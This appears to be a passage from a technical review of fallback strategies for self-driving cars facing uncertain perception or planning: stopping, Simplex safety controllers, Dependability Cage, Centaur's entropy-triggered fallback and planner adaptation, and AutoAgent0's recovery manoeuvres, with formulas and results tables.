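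Stopping on uncertainty warnings greatly improved safety in Michelmore's simulated drives towards a parked car. But that result covers only the dangers in the simulated scenario, and a stopped car on a busy road is a danger whatever made it stop. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, reports that a Tesla Model 3 was stationary on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, with its driver assistance engaged when another vehicle hit it from behind, killing the driver. A nearly identical death had occurred in Florida weeks earlier.

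Pulling over to the shoulder is usually better, but it requires steering, which has just become unreliable. The car therefore needs either a driver or a second controller that can find the edge of the road.

### Switching to a simpler controller

In a Simplex architecture, a complex controller drives the car while a simple, verified one watches and takes over when the car approaches an unsafe state. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier version for cars, Perception Simplex. Its safety layer uses a LiDAR detector with a geometric guarantee. The detector finds any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies

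$$y\ge kx+b$$

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, the guarantee covers an object half a metre high up to 40 metres away. The LiDAR in the team's simulations takes a measurement every half second, so the car may travel that long before it reacts. If it then brakes at 7 m/s², it can stop within 40 metres from at most about 46 mph. The guarantee against a collision would hold only below that speed.

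Perception Simplex could only respond to a missed obstacle by stopping the car completely. The new system first sends the driving model the constraint its plan violates and requests another plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check and otherwise brakes. The safety layer also uses the driving model's lane detection to reduce needless braking. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in the next lane and ignores the rest.

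The guarantee holds only if the sensors and brakes work, obstacles are not moving towards the car, and the lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car can't drive safely without correct lane detection anyway. The assumption is reasonable for a system designed to catch missed obstacles, but it excludes the failure that matters most here. A steering network that follows a strip of old paint has misidentified the lane, and the safety layer isn't required to detect that error unless an obstacle is in the way.

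Using the lane detection also makes one double failure more dangerous than it is with Perception Simplex. Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, and each fault has a 50% chance of spreading to any component that uses the faulty output. The team's formulas then give a 62.5% chance of an unsafe command with the new system, compared with 50% with Perception Simplex and 75% without a safety layer.

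*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with several levels of fallback. At the first level, several neural networks detect objects in parallel, and a monitor excludes any network whose results differ too much from the others. A second monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the car switches to a detector that doesn't use a neural network. This detector groups LiDAR points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. If that isn't enough, the car can make an emergency stop, or a remote operator can change its driving mode or steer it.

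The first two levels replace only the object detection, so the planning and control software must still work. The remote operator needs a working data link and enough time to understand the scene, so this option is better suited to a car that has already stopped. Because the second monitor reacts to unfamiliar objects instead of wrong predictions, it will sometimes switch away from networks that were working well.

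A steering network does not use a list of objects, so the car cannot simply switch to another detector that supplies one. It needs a complete second controller with its own way of locating the lane. The shape-fitting detector could help that controller avoid a parked car, but it does not find lane markings.

### A cautious plan or an adapted planner

Planners that score many candidate paths offer another option, since the car can replace a doubtful path with a cautious one. Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, tested this on Hydra-MDP, a planner that scores 8,192 candidate paths. For their main uncertainty measure, Cluster Entropy, they take 100 of these paths and sort them into five groups, from sharp left to sharp right. They add up the scores in each group and divide by the total, which gives a share $p_a$ for each direction:

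$$H=-\sum_{a=1}^{5}p_a\ln p_a$$

If one direction has 90% of the total and the others share the rest equally, H is 0.46. If two directions have 45% each, with the rest again shared equally, H is 1.06. The alarm threshold is 0.8, half the maximum. Because the measure adds up scores, it also depends on how many paths each group contains. If 80 of the 100 paths went straight ahead, five went in each other direction and all had the same score, H would be 0.78. The monitor would not raise an alarm, even though the planner scored every path equally.

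When the alarm went off, the car's path gave way to the most similar of 20 fallback paths, chosen because they had the best average scores. The team tried four uncertainty measures as the trigger and compared the results with adapting the planner, which they propose as the alternative:

| Method | Driving score | Progress | No at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 90.3 | 86.5 | 98.4 |
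| Fallback, four uncertainty measures | 63.1 to 65.9 | 8.2 to 13.2 | 99.1 to 99.7 |
| Adapted planner | 92.6 | 85.9 | 99.5 |
| Human driver | 94.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 |

The fallback made the plans safer, but the score fell because the car hardly moved. Under the scoring formula, a perfectly safe and comfortable car that makes no progress still gets 58 points, so the fallback scored little better than standing still. This is strong evidence against these 20 paths but weaker evidence against fallbacks in general, since a controller that kept to the lane at half speed might have done much better.

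Cluster Entropy flagged 62.8% of failures, the most of the four measures. Its overall accuracy was 73.6%, lower than the 84.4% that a monitor would get by never raising an alarm. By these figures, it also flagged about 24% of the safe cases, and only about a third of its alarms were correct.

The detection results are hard to reconcile with the driving results. Sima and colleagues define a failure as a driving score of zero, and 15.6% of cases were failures. The average score could then be at most 84.4, but they report 90.3 for the same planner. The alarm rate doesn't fit either, because replacing about 30% of the paths could not reduce progress from 86.5 to 8.2, even if every replacement kept the car still. The two tests probably used different cases or settings, so it would be unwise to use them to calculate how much a single alarm worsens driving.

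To adapt the planner, Centaur computes how each adjustable parameter affects H and averages this gradient over four earlier frames. It then takes one small step that lowers H:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial\theta}$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and η for the step size, 0.0001. The update changes only the part that scores the paths, while the part that interprets the sensor data stays fixed. Separate hardware can compute the gradients while the planner runs, so the update adds little delay. It tends to lower the score of a path that is rated well when the others are rated poorly. In one scene, the planner had selected a slight left turn that allowed too little time before a possible collision, and after the update it drove straight ahead.

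On 229 particularly difficult scenes, adaptation raised the driving score from 56.5 to 74.1, compared with 94.7 for human drivers. In bad weather, the score rose from 35.7 to 60.2. In scenes that required yielding, it fell from 71.6 to 59.3, but there were only 11 of these, too few to tell whether adaptation makes yielding worse.

Lowering entropy makes the planner favor one path more strongly, which helps only if that path is the right one. In one reported failure, the planner was already confident in a poor path before adaptation. Adaptation raised the scores of two sharp-left paths, but not enough to change the plan. This kind of adaptation is therefore least likely to correct the same confident errors that a monitor misses.

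Adaptation can also weaken the alarm. If the car lowers H and then uses H to decide whether to warn the driver, a low value may reflect only the update. The monitor should at least use the value from before the update, or a different signal. Thresholds and proofs for the original parameters would also need rechecking.

These tests were all open-loop, so they don't show what happens when the car follows an adapted planner's path and the planner then adapts again to the result. An ordinary steering network would also need a different measure, because it outputs a single angle, not a distribution over directions whose entropy the car could reduce.

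### Recovery manoeuvres

*AutoAgent0*, which was tested in closed loop, does not change the planner's parameters. It checks each planned path against fixed rules, using a separate detector that combines camera and LiDAR data. If no path passes, a language model chooses a manoeuvre such as creeping forward, passing an obstacle or reversing. The rule checker then tests the resulting path. If that path fails, the language model uses the reasons for the failure to choose again.

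Adding the parts one at a time shows what each contributes:

| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule checks and braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better scene detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Rule checks and braking prevented most of the collisions but did not get more cars to their destination. Better detection reduced collisions further and helped more cars arrive. Adding recovery manoeuvres freed many blocked cars but led to nearly three times as many collisions as braking alone. Whether the manoeuvres are worthwhile depends on how severe those collisions are, which the collision count doesn't measure.

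Choosing the right manoeuvre mattered more than having manoeuvres available. When the system picked them at random, success fell from 74.0% to 73.0% and collisions rose to 0.210 per route. The full system succeeded on 90.3% of routes when it had perfect information about the scene, so detection errors still caused a good share of its failures.

The language model takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre, and a car at 30 mph covers about 27 metres in two seconds. The car therefore has to be slow or stationary before this kind of recovery can begin, so a person or another system must handle the first moments after the alarm.
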